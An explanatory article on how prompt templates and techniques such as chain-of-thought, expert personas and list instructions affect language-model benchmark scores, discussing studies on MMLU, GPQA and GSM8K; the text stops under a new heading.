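# How Prompt Techniques Change the Results of Language Model Evaluations

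## Prompt templates and the four techniques

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers, governments and researchers evaluate these models by asking them a fixed set of questions and reporting the share of correct answers. The evaluator places each question inside other text, which includes an instruction and sometimes a role for the model to play or a rule about the form of the answer. All of this text affects the model's output, so the score depends on both the model and the text around the questions.

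A prompt technique is the kind of request that the surrounding text makes. Direct instruction asks for the answer, with no reasoning and no role. A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks the model to write out reasoning before its answer. A role-play prompt tells the model to answer as a given person or expert, called the persona. A list instruction either states its requirements as a list or asks for the answer as a list.

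### From a question to a score

A prompt template is the fixed text around a question, with a slot where the question goes. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes a template as a function that replaces a variable with some text to produce a prompt, the complete input to the model. An item is the question without its template. An evaluator can use one template for thousands of items and can put the same item into any number of templates.

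Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps these parts separate in its code. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, an evaluation consists of a dataset of items, a solver that obtains an answer to each item, and a scorer that grades the answers. One of its examples uses mathematics problems. The template contains instructions to solve the problem and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". Inspect inserts a problem into the template and sends the prompt to the model. The scorer searches the model's response for the answer line. If it finds one, it uses a large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge in this role, to check whether the expression there is equivalent to the reference answer, as 2x+3 is to 3+2x. If it finds no answer line, it marks the item wrong, even if the correct expression appears elsewhere in the response.

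The last step is an average. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, describes a common method as taking the grand mean of the question scores. With n items, k attempts at each, and a score s of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, the accuracy under template T is

accuracy(T) = (1 / nk) × the sum of s(i, j, T) over all items i and all attempts j.

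The formula has a place for T, but published scores usually come without one, because evaluators commonly use one template per task.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several before the question so that the model can infer the task and the answer format from them. Many models also accept a system prompt, a separate message that comes before the user's message and usually contains standing instructions. Evaluators often put a persona in the system prompt, but it can also go in the same message as the question.

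Other settings affect how the model turns a prompt into text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Temperature controls how closely the choice of token follows those probabilities. At temperature t, the software raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Greedy decoding involves no chance and always picks the most probable token. Software usually uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0.

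Even so, outputs can vary at temperature 0, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns of this and recommends several attempts per item to measure sampling noise, the variation between repeated answers to exactly the same prompt.

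Three benchmarks (fixed sets of items with reference answers) come up again and again in research on templates:

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced, tests knowledge of 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, with four-option questions.
- GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 multiple-choice questions.
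- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tests grade-school arithmetic with word problems that take two to eight steps.

The settings can differ a good deal between evaluations and even within one. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 when they sampled one answer per problem and 0.7 when they sampled 100. The configuration in Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* specifies five attempts at each of the 198 questions at temperature 0.6, so the score is an average over 990 outputs.

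### One question in four templates

The item below is a question about average speed. The car covers 240 km in 3 hours, so the correct option is B. Option C is the wrong answer you get by averaging the two speeds.

With a direct instruction, the prompt might read:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Reply with the letter
of the correct option and nothing else.

A car travels 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour.
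What is its average speed for the whole journey?
(A) 75 km/h
(B) 80 km/h
(C) 82.5 km/h
(D) 90 km/h
```

As a chain-of-thought prompt:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Think step by step and
write out your reasoning. Then end with a line that reads "Answer:"
followed by the letter of the correct option.

A car travels 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour.
What is its average speed for the whole journey?
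(A) 75 km/h
(B) 80 km/h
(C) 82.5 km/h
(D) 90 km/h
```

As a role-play prompt:

```
You are an experienced physics teacher. Answer the multiple-choice
question below as you would for a student in your class. State the
letter of the correct option.
```

A car travels 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour.
What is its average speed for the whole journey?
(A) 75 km/h
(B) 80 km/h
(C) 82.5 km/h
(D) 90 km/h
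```

And with a list instruction:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Follow these rules:
- Read all four options before you choose.
- Choose exactly one option.
- Reply with the letter of that option.

A car travels 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour.
What is its average speed for the whole journey?
(A) 75 km/h
(B) 80 km/h
(C) 82.5 km/h
(D) 90 km/h
```

All four templates contain the same item, character for character. The direct template rules out any explanation with the phrase "and nothing else". The chain-of-thought template replaces that phrase with "Think step by step and write out your reasoning". The role-play template assigns the persona in its opening sentence, then adds "as you would for a student in your class" to specify how the model should use it. The list template differs mainly in layout, with its rules on separate lines. Its list is in the instructions,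 whereas a template that asked for one bullet point on the merits of each option would put the list in the answer.

All four templates are zero-shot. Adding solved questions above the item would make any of them few-shot without changing the technique, as long as the examples follow the same pattern as the request.

### Where the four sit in the Prompt Report

Schulhoff and colleagues reviewed 1,565 papers and catalogued 58 text-based techniques in six categories. The first two are zero-shot and few-shot prompting. Thought generation covers prompts that elicit written reasoning, and decomposition covers prompts that break a problem into smaller ones. In ensembling, the evaluator collects several answers and combines them, often by majority vote. In self-criticism, the model reviews its own output. Some techniques could fit more than one category, so the researchers placed each in the one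 that seemed most relevant.

The catalogue lists role-play as role prompting, a zero-shot technique, and places chain-of-thought under thought generation. Chain-of-thought began as a few-shot technique in which the prompt included a worked example with its reasoning. The zero-shot version adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step."

The survey has no entry for direct instruction, which appears only as the baseline, an instruction and a question with no special technique added. It has no entry for list instructions either. The closest thing is output formatting, which Schulhoff and colleagues count as a component of a prompt, not a technique. Dividing a prompt into clearly marked sections, a related practice, makes up 7.83% of the technique uses recorded in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software code. Role assignment makes up over 45%. Those prompts come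 from applications, not evaluations, but they suggest that personas and visible structure are part of ordinary practice.

### A new wording or a new request

Take the direct template and reword it: "Choose the correct option for the question below. Output only its letter." Or leave the words alone and print the options as "A." instead of "(A)". Either way the request is what it was before. If the model answers B to the original and C to the reworded version, nothing in the request accounts for the difference, and the change looks like a fault in the model. (It could also be a fault in the paraphrase, if the new words turn out to mean something slightly different.)

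Switching from the direct template to the chain-of-thought template lengthens the output from one letter to several lines by design. A change in the final letter from C to B would be the kind of improvement people use the technique to get.

A new technique is meant to change only some parts of the output. With the physics teacher persona, the model should sound like a teacher and might warn the class about option C. But the persona gives it no reason to pick a different letter, since the average speed is 80 km/h whoever works it out. To judge a change of technique, evaluators have to specify beforehand which parts of the output should change and which should stay the same.

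The number of words changed in a prompt doesn't reliably show whether the request has changed. Deleting "and nothing else" from the direct template removes only three words, but it changes the request by allowing the model to explain its answer. Replacing "Let's think step by step" with "First, let's think about this logically", another phrase in the survey, changes most of the words but still asks for written reasoning.

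Researchers do not classify borderline cases consistently. Schulhoff and colleagues list Plan-and-Solve, which asks the model to devise a plan and then carry it out, as a separate technique under decomposition. But when they compared techniques on MMLU questions, they ran it as one of three phrasings of zero-shot chain-of-thought. Both choices are defensible, but researchers have to state where they draw the line, because it affects how widely scores vary within one technique.

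That comparison is also a useful model because it used several templates for each technique. For the plain zero-shot baseline, the researchers combined three phrasings of the instruction with two layouts of the question, which gave six templates that all make the same request. They varied the other techniques in a similar way. This lets readers check whether the gap between two techniques is larger than the gaps among wordings of the same one, which they couldn't do with a single template for each.

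Prompt sensitivity is how much outputs or scores change when the template changes but the item stays the same. The term covers both paraphrasing the template and switching to another technique. High sensitivity to paraphrasing is evidence of unreliability, but equally high sensitivity to a switch of technique may at least partly reflect the model following its instructions.

### What else changes with the technique

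The example shows why the difference in accuracy between two of the four templates on a whole benchmark can't be treated as the effect of the technique.

| Template | Words in the instruction | What the reply may contain besides the letter | Where the letter appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16 | Nothing | It is the whole reply |
| Chain-of-thought | 30 | Reasoning of any length | On the last line, after "Answer:" |
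| Role-play | 27 | Anything suited to a class | Anywhere |
| List | 26 | Anything the rules leave open | Anywhere |

If the chain-of-thought template scores higher than the role-play template, the gap combines any effects of the written reasoning, the answer format and the wording. The chain-of-thought template specifies where the answer goes, and a scorer that looks for "Answer:" will miss a correct letter in the middle of the role-play teacher's explanation. Some of the gap might also come from wording differences that would change scores even between two paraphrases of the same request.

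Templates in actual use similarly combine several instructions. The system prompt for the security evaluation in UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes both a computer security expert persona and a request for a short response of a few words. Deleting that prompt to measure the persona's effect would also remove the length limit. Inspect's standard chain-of-thought template, described in UK AISI's *Solvers*, also includes an instruction to put the final answer on its own line, to make scoring easier. In EvalScope's *LLM Benchmarks*, the default template for AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, combines a request for a step-by-step solution with one for a boxed answer, so evaluators who use the default are already using a prompt technique.

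Sometimes the procedure changes along with the text. The GSM8K templates in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) include a direct version, which uses one call to the model and contains only the question and a cue for the answer. The chain-of-thought version uses two calls. The model writes its reasoning in the first, then gives its answer in the second, where the prompt includes that reasoning.

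Scoring can also change. In the original MMLU procedure, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the model's choice. The model writes nothing under this procedure, so it cannot reason in text before answering. A chain-of-thought version has the model write out its reasoning, and the letter must then be extracted from that text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used such a version of MMLU and added parsing rules, with both a strict and a flexible method of extracting the letter.

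An evaluator can remove some of these differences by constructing the templates carefully. To isolate the effect of the persona, they can put "You are an experienced physics teacher" before the unchanged direct template. To isolate the effect of the list layout, they can split the direct template's sentences into bullet points without adding rules. Chain-of-thought is harder to isolate because the model must write out reasoning that the direct template prohibits. Even if the two templates share an answer line and a scorer, the outputs will differ in length. An evaluator could pad the direct answer with filler to test whether length alone matters, but the padded template would no longer be a direct instruction.

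## Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

A model computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. With a direct template, the model gives only an answer letter, so the letter depends on the prompt alone. With a chain-of-thought template, the model writes out its reasoning first, which may take several hundred tokens, and the letter depends on that reasoning as well.

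For the average-speed item, the direct template requires the model to get from two distances and two times to "B" within the computation for a single token, and the model's number of layers limits that computation. Under the chain-of-thought template, the model can write "150 + 90 = 240", then "2 + 1 = 3", then "240 / 3 = 80", and then it only has to match a number to an option. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending computation beyond the model's layers. Mistakes in the written steps also carry forward. A model that writes "the average of 75 and 90 is 82.5" has written text that supports option C.

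In symbols, with x for the prompt, r for the reasoning and a for the answer, a direct answer comes straight from P(a | x). Under a chain-of-thought template,

P(a | x) = the sum of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r) over every reasoning r the model might write.

Each run produces only one chain of reasoning, r. Unless decoding is greedy, two runs on the same prompt can produce different reasoning and different answer letters.

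The written steps don't always affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for steps that had a lasting effect on the likely outcome of a response. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step. These steps were less common on GSM8K and on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, which suggests that on easier items the answer is often settled before the reasoning starts.

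### Direct, default and step by step

Evaluators often describe the comparison as "with and without chain-of-thought", but "without" can mean either that the template forbids reasoning or that it doesn't mention it. Many models still reason in the second case.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older, small models on GSM8K. Given only the problem, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3%. When the researchers started its response with "Let's think step by step", it scored 81.4%. With the same opening, Mathstral-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, went from 83.8% to 86.1%.

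A problem about the amount of water in a mixture of two drinks illustrates the difference. Mathstral worked through numbered steps to the correct answer, 15 litres. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 while explaining its answer, then returned to 16. The researchers chose this problem for the contrast and note that Llama sometimes reasons well unprompted. Llama's default here was close to a direct answer with an explanation attached, while Mathstral's was already a chain of thought. The 14-point and 2-point gains therefore mostly reflect each model's default behavior and don't measure how much either model depends on reasoning.

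Solved examples can even lower a model's score. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set in the prompt, almost 10 points below its score with no examples or instructions. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples forced the model to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. Model developers often report few-shot chain-of-thought scores, so some of those scores may be too low.

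Reasoning models further complicate the three conditions because they are trained to reason before answering, whether or not the prompt requests it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that every frontier model now reasons and that OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from "none" to "max". This setting is separate from the template, so an instruction to answer directly may shorten the visible reply without removing the earlier reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to report both the template and the setting.

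### The Wharton study

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested three conditions. The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step." The default condition had neither instruction and also omitted a line that fixed the answer's format, so it differs from the other two in more than the request for reasoning.

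The study tested eight models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, asking each question 25 times per condition, for 4,950 answers per model in each condition. It measured each model's average score and counted the questions the model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them, and in a majority. The table shows the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in questions always correct |
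|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Significant fall |
| Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | No significant change |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4% (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1% | No notable change |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9% | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3% | −13.1% |

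The five non-reasoning models all improved on average with the step-by-step prompt, but only Sonnet 3.5 clearly improved on both measures. The prompt also made all five slower, by 35% to 600%. For the reasoning models, it added 20% to 80% to the response time and changed results by about 3% in either direction.

The direct prompt forbids the model to reason, so a 13.5% gain over it could equally be described as a loss from that restriction. Meincke and colleagues say in their abstract that many recent models reasoned without being asked, and that asking these models to reason had little impact. Someone who adds "Think step by step" to an ordinary prompt therefore shouldn't expect the gains in the table.

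The small changes for reasoning models need similarly careful interpretation. These models use their trained reasoning under both prompts, so the comparison tests the effect of an extra instruction, not whether reasoning helps them.

### How an average can rise while consistency falls

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each trial, its chance of being right in all 25 trials is p to the power 25. That chance is 100% at p = 1 but only about 47% at p = 0.97. A small risk of error on easy questions therefore barely lowers the average but greatly reduces the number of questions the model always answers correctly.

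Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which 40 are easy for the model and 60 are hard.

| | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, easy questions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Chance of a correct answer, hard questions | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average score | 46% | 62.8% |
| Questions expected to be correct 25 times out of 25 | 40 | About 19 |

The average rises by almost 17 points because accuracy on the hard questions improves so much. The number of questions the model always answers correctly falls by more than half, because the hard questions never counted toward it and the model now occasionally gets the easy ones wrong. Meincke and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, saying that written reasoning helps with difficult questions but introduces occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

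The size of the drop also depends on the number of trials. With 10 trials instead of 25, the step-by-step column would show about 29 questions always answered correctly, so a figure for perfect consistency means little without the number of trials.

An older study found a similar split with a different kind of stability. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, kept the template fixed and made small alterations to the item. They put the original and n altered versions to the model, counted how often the most common answer appeared (f), and defined sensitivity as

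s = 1 − f / (n + 1).

If eight of ten versions get the same answer, s is 0.2. This is not prompt sensitivity, since the template stays the same.

Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and accuracy across all the prompts they tested, strong enough that they proposed low sensitivity as a stand-in for accuracy when no reference answers are available. Chain-of-thought prompting went against this trend. Compared with a plain instruction, it raised average accuracy over three models from 0.711 to 0.729, but it also raised average sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270. All three models became more sensitive, and one, Flan-T5-11B, also became less accurate. The accuracy gain is small and the models date from 2023 or earlier, but the result shows that a technique can improve accuracy without making answers more stable, so evaluators who care about both need to measure them separately.

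### Which tasks benefit

Two large studies from 2024 looked at how the effect varies by task. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the effect sizes are historical.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) begins with a meta-analysis of 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, found among 4,642 papers from three conferences. Across 1,218 comparisons, chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

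Because published papers might over-represent successes, the researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They checked where the answer appeared in each output to confirm that the direct prompts produced early answers, and they adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset. The gains from step-by-step reasoning reached 66.9% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Datasets on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Of the 182 model-and-dataset pairs outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant benefit, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

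Because MMLU mixes many subjects, Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate.

The split depends on the model's response as well as the question. The average-speed item contains no equals sign, but it would fall in the mathematical group if a model wrote "240 / 3 = 80". If a model worked through the same item in words, it might fall in the other group. The best reading of the finding is that chain-of-thought helps when the reasoning turns into calculation.

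To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers separated planning from execution. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a GSM8K problem. They then compared having the model answer straight from the plan, having it work through the plan step by step, and running the plan in ordinary software. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it step by step helped much more, and running it in software usually did best. Chain-of-thought seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, which fits the account of generation above.

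Sprague and colleagues also point out that a chain-of-thought answer uses much more computation than a direct one. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by generating several direct answers and taking a vote.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers scores

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for cases where chain-of-thought fails. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and tested models on each task with and without chain-of-thought. On three of the six, models did much worse with chain-of-thought.

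The first task used artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for generating strings of letters. The model saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new one followed the same rules. Across 4,400 problems, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought. Claude 3 Opus lost 8 points with chain-of-thought, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The study's largest drop, 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, a different model, so it can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

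In a face-recognition task, six models had to pick out a person from five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. All six scored lower with chain-of-thought, five of them significantly. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The written reasoning describes the faces in words, which loses the details that distinguish similar faces.

The vehicle task is the most informative of the three because it shows how the reasoning went wrong. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get every label right. With chain-of-thought it needed 12.5, and its accuracy levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule. Chain-of-thought also did worse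 in an easier version, where a two-valued feature that always matched the label replaced the licence plate. It caught up with direct answering only when strongly worded prompts explicitly told the model to match licence plates, which shows that the model could reason its way to the right labels but used the wrong strategy by default.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. On a test of logical inconsistency, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a task about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, but Llama 3.1 70B often failed to return any answer after reasoning.

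Liu and colleagues selected these tasks because they expected losses on them, so the results don't show how common such losses are. They drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and none had as large an average loss as Liu's six tasks. This supports their method of finding failures and confirms that the tasks are unusual.

### How much of a loss can truncation explain?

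Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, report a loss on ordinary exam questions. They tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It scored 47.6% with a direct template and 41.9% with a chain-of-thought template. The chain-of-thought template turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of 238 questions or 5.7 points. (Their counts of questions that both templates got right or both got wrong don't match these scores. Those counts imply 54.1% and 48.4%, but the gap is the same.)

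The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning overrides patterns the model learned from medical text. Another possible explanation is that they limited every response to 256 tokens and marked unreadable answers wrong. That limit is plenty for a single-letter answer but can cut off a discussion of four diagnoses.

Unreadable answers made up 1.4% of the direct responses and 2.1% of the chain-of-thought responses. That difference is about 29 questions, so it can explain only a small part of the net loss of 238, as Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue.

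A response that is cut off can still be scored, because the scoring software took the first valid letter it found. In one printed example, the correct answer is D, candidiasis. The model's response starts with option A, tuberculosis, which it calls rare in children, then moves on to option B and stops at the token limit. As printed, the response never reaches D or states a choice, but it was counted as an A. The prompt asks the model to analyse each option, which makes a response likely to begin with "A".

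If this happened often, the chain-of-thought results would contain too many As, and they do. A was the correct option for 32.2% of the questions, but the direct template produced it 45.9% of the time and the chain-of-thought template 52.3%.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible size. Let x be the share of chain-of-thought responses that counted as A only because of the token limit or the letter-finding rule, and assume A happened to be correct for 32.2% of them. Let a be the share of As among the remaining responses, and c their accuracy. Then

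x + (1 − x)a = 0.523

0.322x + (1 − x)c = 0.419

If the remaining responses favoured A as much as the direct ones did (a = 0.459), x is about 12% and c is 43.2%. If they chose A only as often as it was correct (a = 0.322), x is about 30% and c is 46.0%. Misread responses would then account for between 1.3 and 4.1 points of the 5.7-point loss. This estimate depends on the misread questions being no harder than the others, but they may have been harder, since harder questions probably get longer responses.

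Truncation and parsing could plausibly explain anywhere from a quarter of the loss to most of it. The study doesn't report how many responses hit the limit. That number would narrow the range. A better test would raise the limit and take the letter from the final answer. Some of the loss may well be genuine. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named the right antidote, atropine, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

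Sadanandan and Behzadan's best method took the most probable option letter as the answer, as in the original MMLU procedure, without having the model write one. MedGemma-4B scored 51.8% this way, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% on a subset of 1,000 questions. They conclude that the models "know" more than their generated text shows.

The 4.2-point advantage over the direct template is odd, however. Both methods are deterministic because the researchers set the temperature to 0. If a direct reply begins with a letter, that letter is the most probable one, so the two methods should agree. The gap must come from replies that began with something else, from how the software read the replies, or from another difference in the set-up. The gap is good evidence that the procedure affects the score, but weaker evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

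### Current reasoning models

Asking for reasoning in the prompt does very little when the model already reasons. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Scores on two sets of factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 points. They conclude that the phrase helps with recall but not with mathematics, where training has already taught the models to reason well. Their largest model, GPT-5.2, doesn't fit that conclusion. It improved by 0.7 and 1.1 points on the factual questions and by 1.2 points on MATH, all statistically significant.

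Removing the reasoning has a much bigger effect. When Ma and Hewitt forced the models to leave their reasoning empty, factual recall fell by an average of 6.9 points, and GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 80.9% to 25.9% on MATH. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events into five types, compared the same models with reasoning on and off over 1,500 items. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% with reasoning and 48.9% without. GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model also gained at least 7 points. Classification isn't obviously mathematical, so trained reasoning may help on more kinds of tasks than Sprague and colleagues found for prompted reasoning in 2024.

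Reasoning can be hard to turn off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, the last drawn from GSM8K and MATH. They used an LLM judge to detect explicit reasoning in the visible response, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table shows how often reasoning appeared when they disabled the models' thinking mode or set it to its minimum, and when they also added "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

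| Question type | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode off, plus the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

With thinking off, the models wrote out their reasoning in the reply. An evaluator who compares "thinking" with "no thinking" on GSM8K may therefore be comparing two forms of chain-of-thought. The strict instruction came closer to a true direct-answer condition. It lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. Accuracy stayed at around 85% on yes/no questions and changed only modestly on multiple-choice questions.

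Lei and colleagues also started the model's reply with "The answer is", so that it had to answer immediately. They scored only that first answer, even if the model corrected itself later. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to forcing the answer token to come first. Across four models, accuracy was lower than with thinking off alone by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open-ended questions, where the model must construct the answer itself.

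Recent commercial models can still score much higher with a chain-of-thought template than with a direct one. In *Omanic* (2026), a test of questions that require several linked facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.0% on multiple choice with a direct prompt and 76.7% with chain-of-thought. But *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that a chain-of-thought prompt lowered the older Llama 3.1's score from 30.0% to 27.4%, while trained reasoning helped Qwen3 and GPT-5.

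Reasoning still hurts performance on some tasks. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examined sentences such as "some of the students passed", which listeners usually take to mean that not all of them did. On one test, thinking reduced recognition of this implied meaning from 100% to 65.2%, but it raised detection of cases where the context cancels that meaning, from 46.4% to 94.2%. Whether thinking helps therefore depends on which of the two the evaluator counts. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent and hurt on some trick questions about physics and wording.

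*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models fail more often on questions about what other people believe when their reasoning is longer. This correlation could arise because difficult questions lead to longer reasoning. But limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which makes it more likely that the length itself causes some of them.

Even with current models, chain-of-thought can appear to hurt performance because of how answers are scored. In *Omanic*, it improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy but lowered its score on open-ended versions, which the benchmark grades by how closely the words match a reference answer. The researchers read the responses and found that the chain-of-thought ones were much longer.

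## Role-play and expert personas

A persona changes the kind of writer a language model imitates. Models learn by continuing text, and text by experts is more often right than text by other people. A prompt that opens with "You are a world-class physicist" should therefore lead the model to continue as a physicist would and get more physics questions right. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, an article on simulated characters, describes a prompt as the initial conditions for an agent, which the model simulates by predicting what comes next. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a paper on personas and training, reports the usual intuition that a persona activates a more relevant part of the model's knowledge.

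In symbols, with x for the prompt, a for the answer and w for a kind of writer,

P(a | x) = the sum of P(w | x) × P(a | x, w) over every kind of writer w.

This picture is a simplification, since a model doesn't contain a list of writers, but it helps show what a persona could do. A persona changes the weights P(w | x) but not what each writer knows. Suppose a competent writer is right 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. If the model weights them equally, it scores 60%, and an expert persona that gives all the weight to the competent writer adds 20 points. If the developer has already trained the model to act as a knowledgeable assistant, the competent writer might have 95% of the weight. The model then scores 78%, and the same persona can add only 2 points, while one that gave all the weight to the careless writer would lower the score by 38. In this picture, a persona can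 lower a modern chat model's score much more than it can raise it.

A persona can also change the tone and length of a response, whether the model agrees to answer, and how much it appears to know. For example, a model told to play a toddler may be following its instructions well when it gets a chemistry question wrong.

### Expert roles on hard exam questions

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested role prompts in their guidance to users. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), another report from the Wharton group, tested this advice by comparing twelve prompt conditions on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One condition had no persona. Eight assigned a "world-class expert" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three assigned a layperson, a young child who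 sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese."

The study used the GPQA Diamond questions and 300 questions from the engineering, law and chemistry parts of MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question. As in the group's chain-of-thought study, each model answered every question 25 times per condition. The temperature was 1, and all prompts were zero-shot.

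On GPQA, no expert persona significantly improved any model's score. Matching the expert to the question didn't help either; a physics expert persona did no better than the baseline on physics questions. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). There is no good reason to expect that gain, and a study with dozens of comparisons will occasionally produce such a result by chance.

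On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models again showed no significant gain from any expert, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score improved with five expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8) with the engineering expert. These five results aren't independent, because each comparison uses the same baseline. The toddler and layperson personas lowered the same model's score, so the improvement can't come just from adding a sentence to the prompt. Basil and colleagues treat the improvement as a quirk of the model, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash showed nothing similar.

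Low-knowledge personas had a clearer effect. All three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models. The losses tended to be larger for personas that implied less knowledge.

The study's standard system prompt already contained a mild persona: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The study therefore measured what a named field of expertise adds to that persona, which makes a null result for experts more likely. The average effects were small, but there were large changes on individual questions, in both directions.

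### A lower score with the same knowledge

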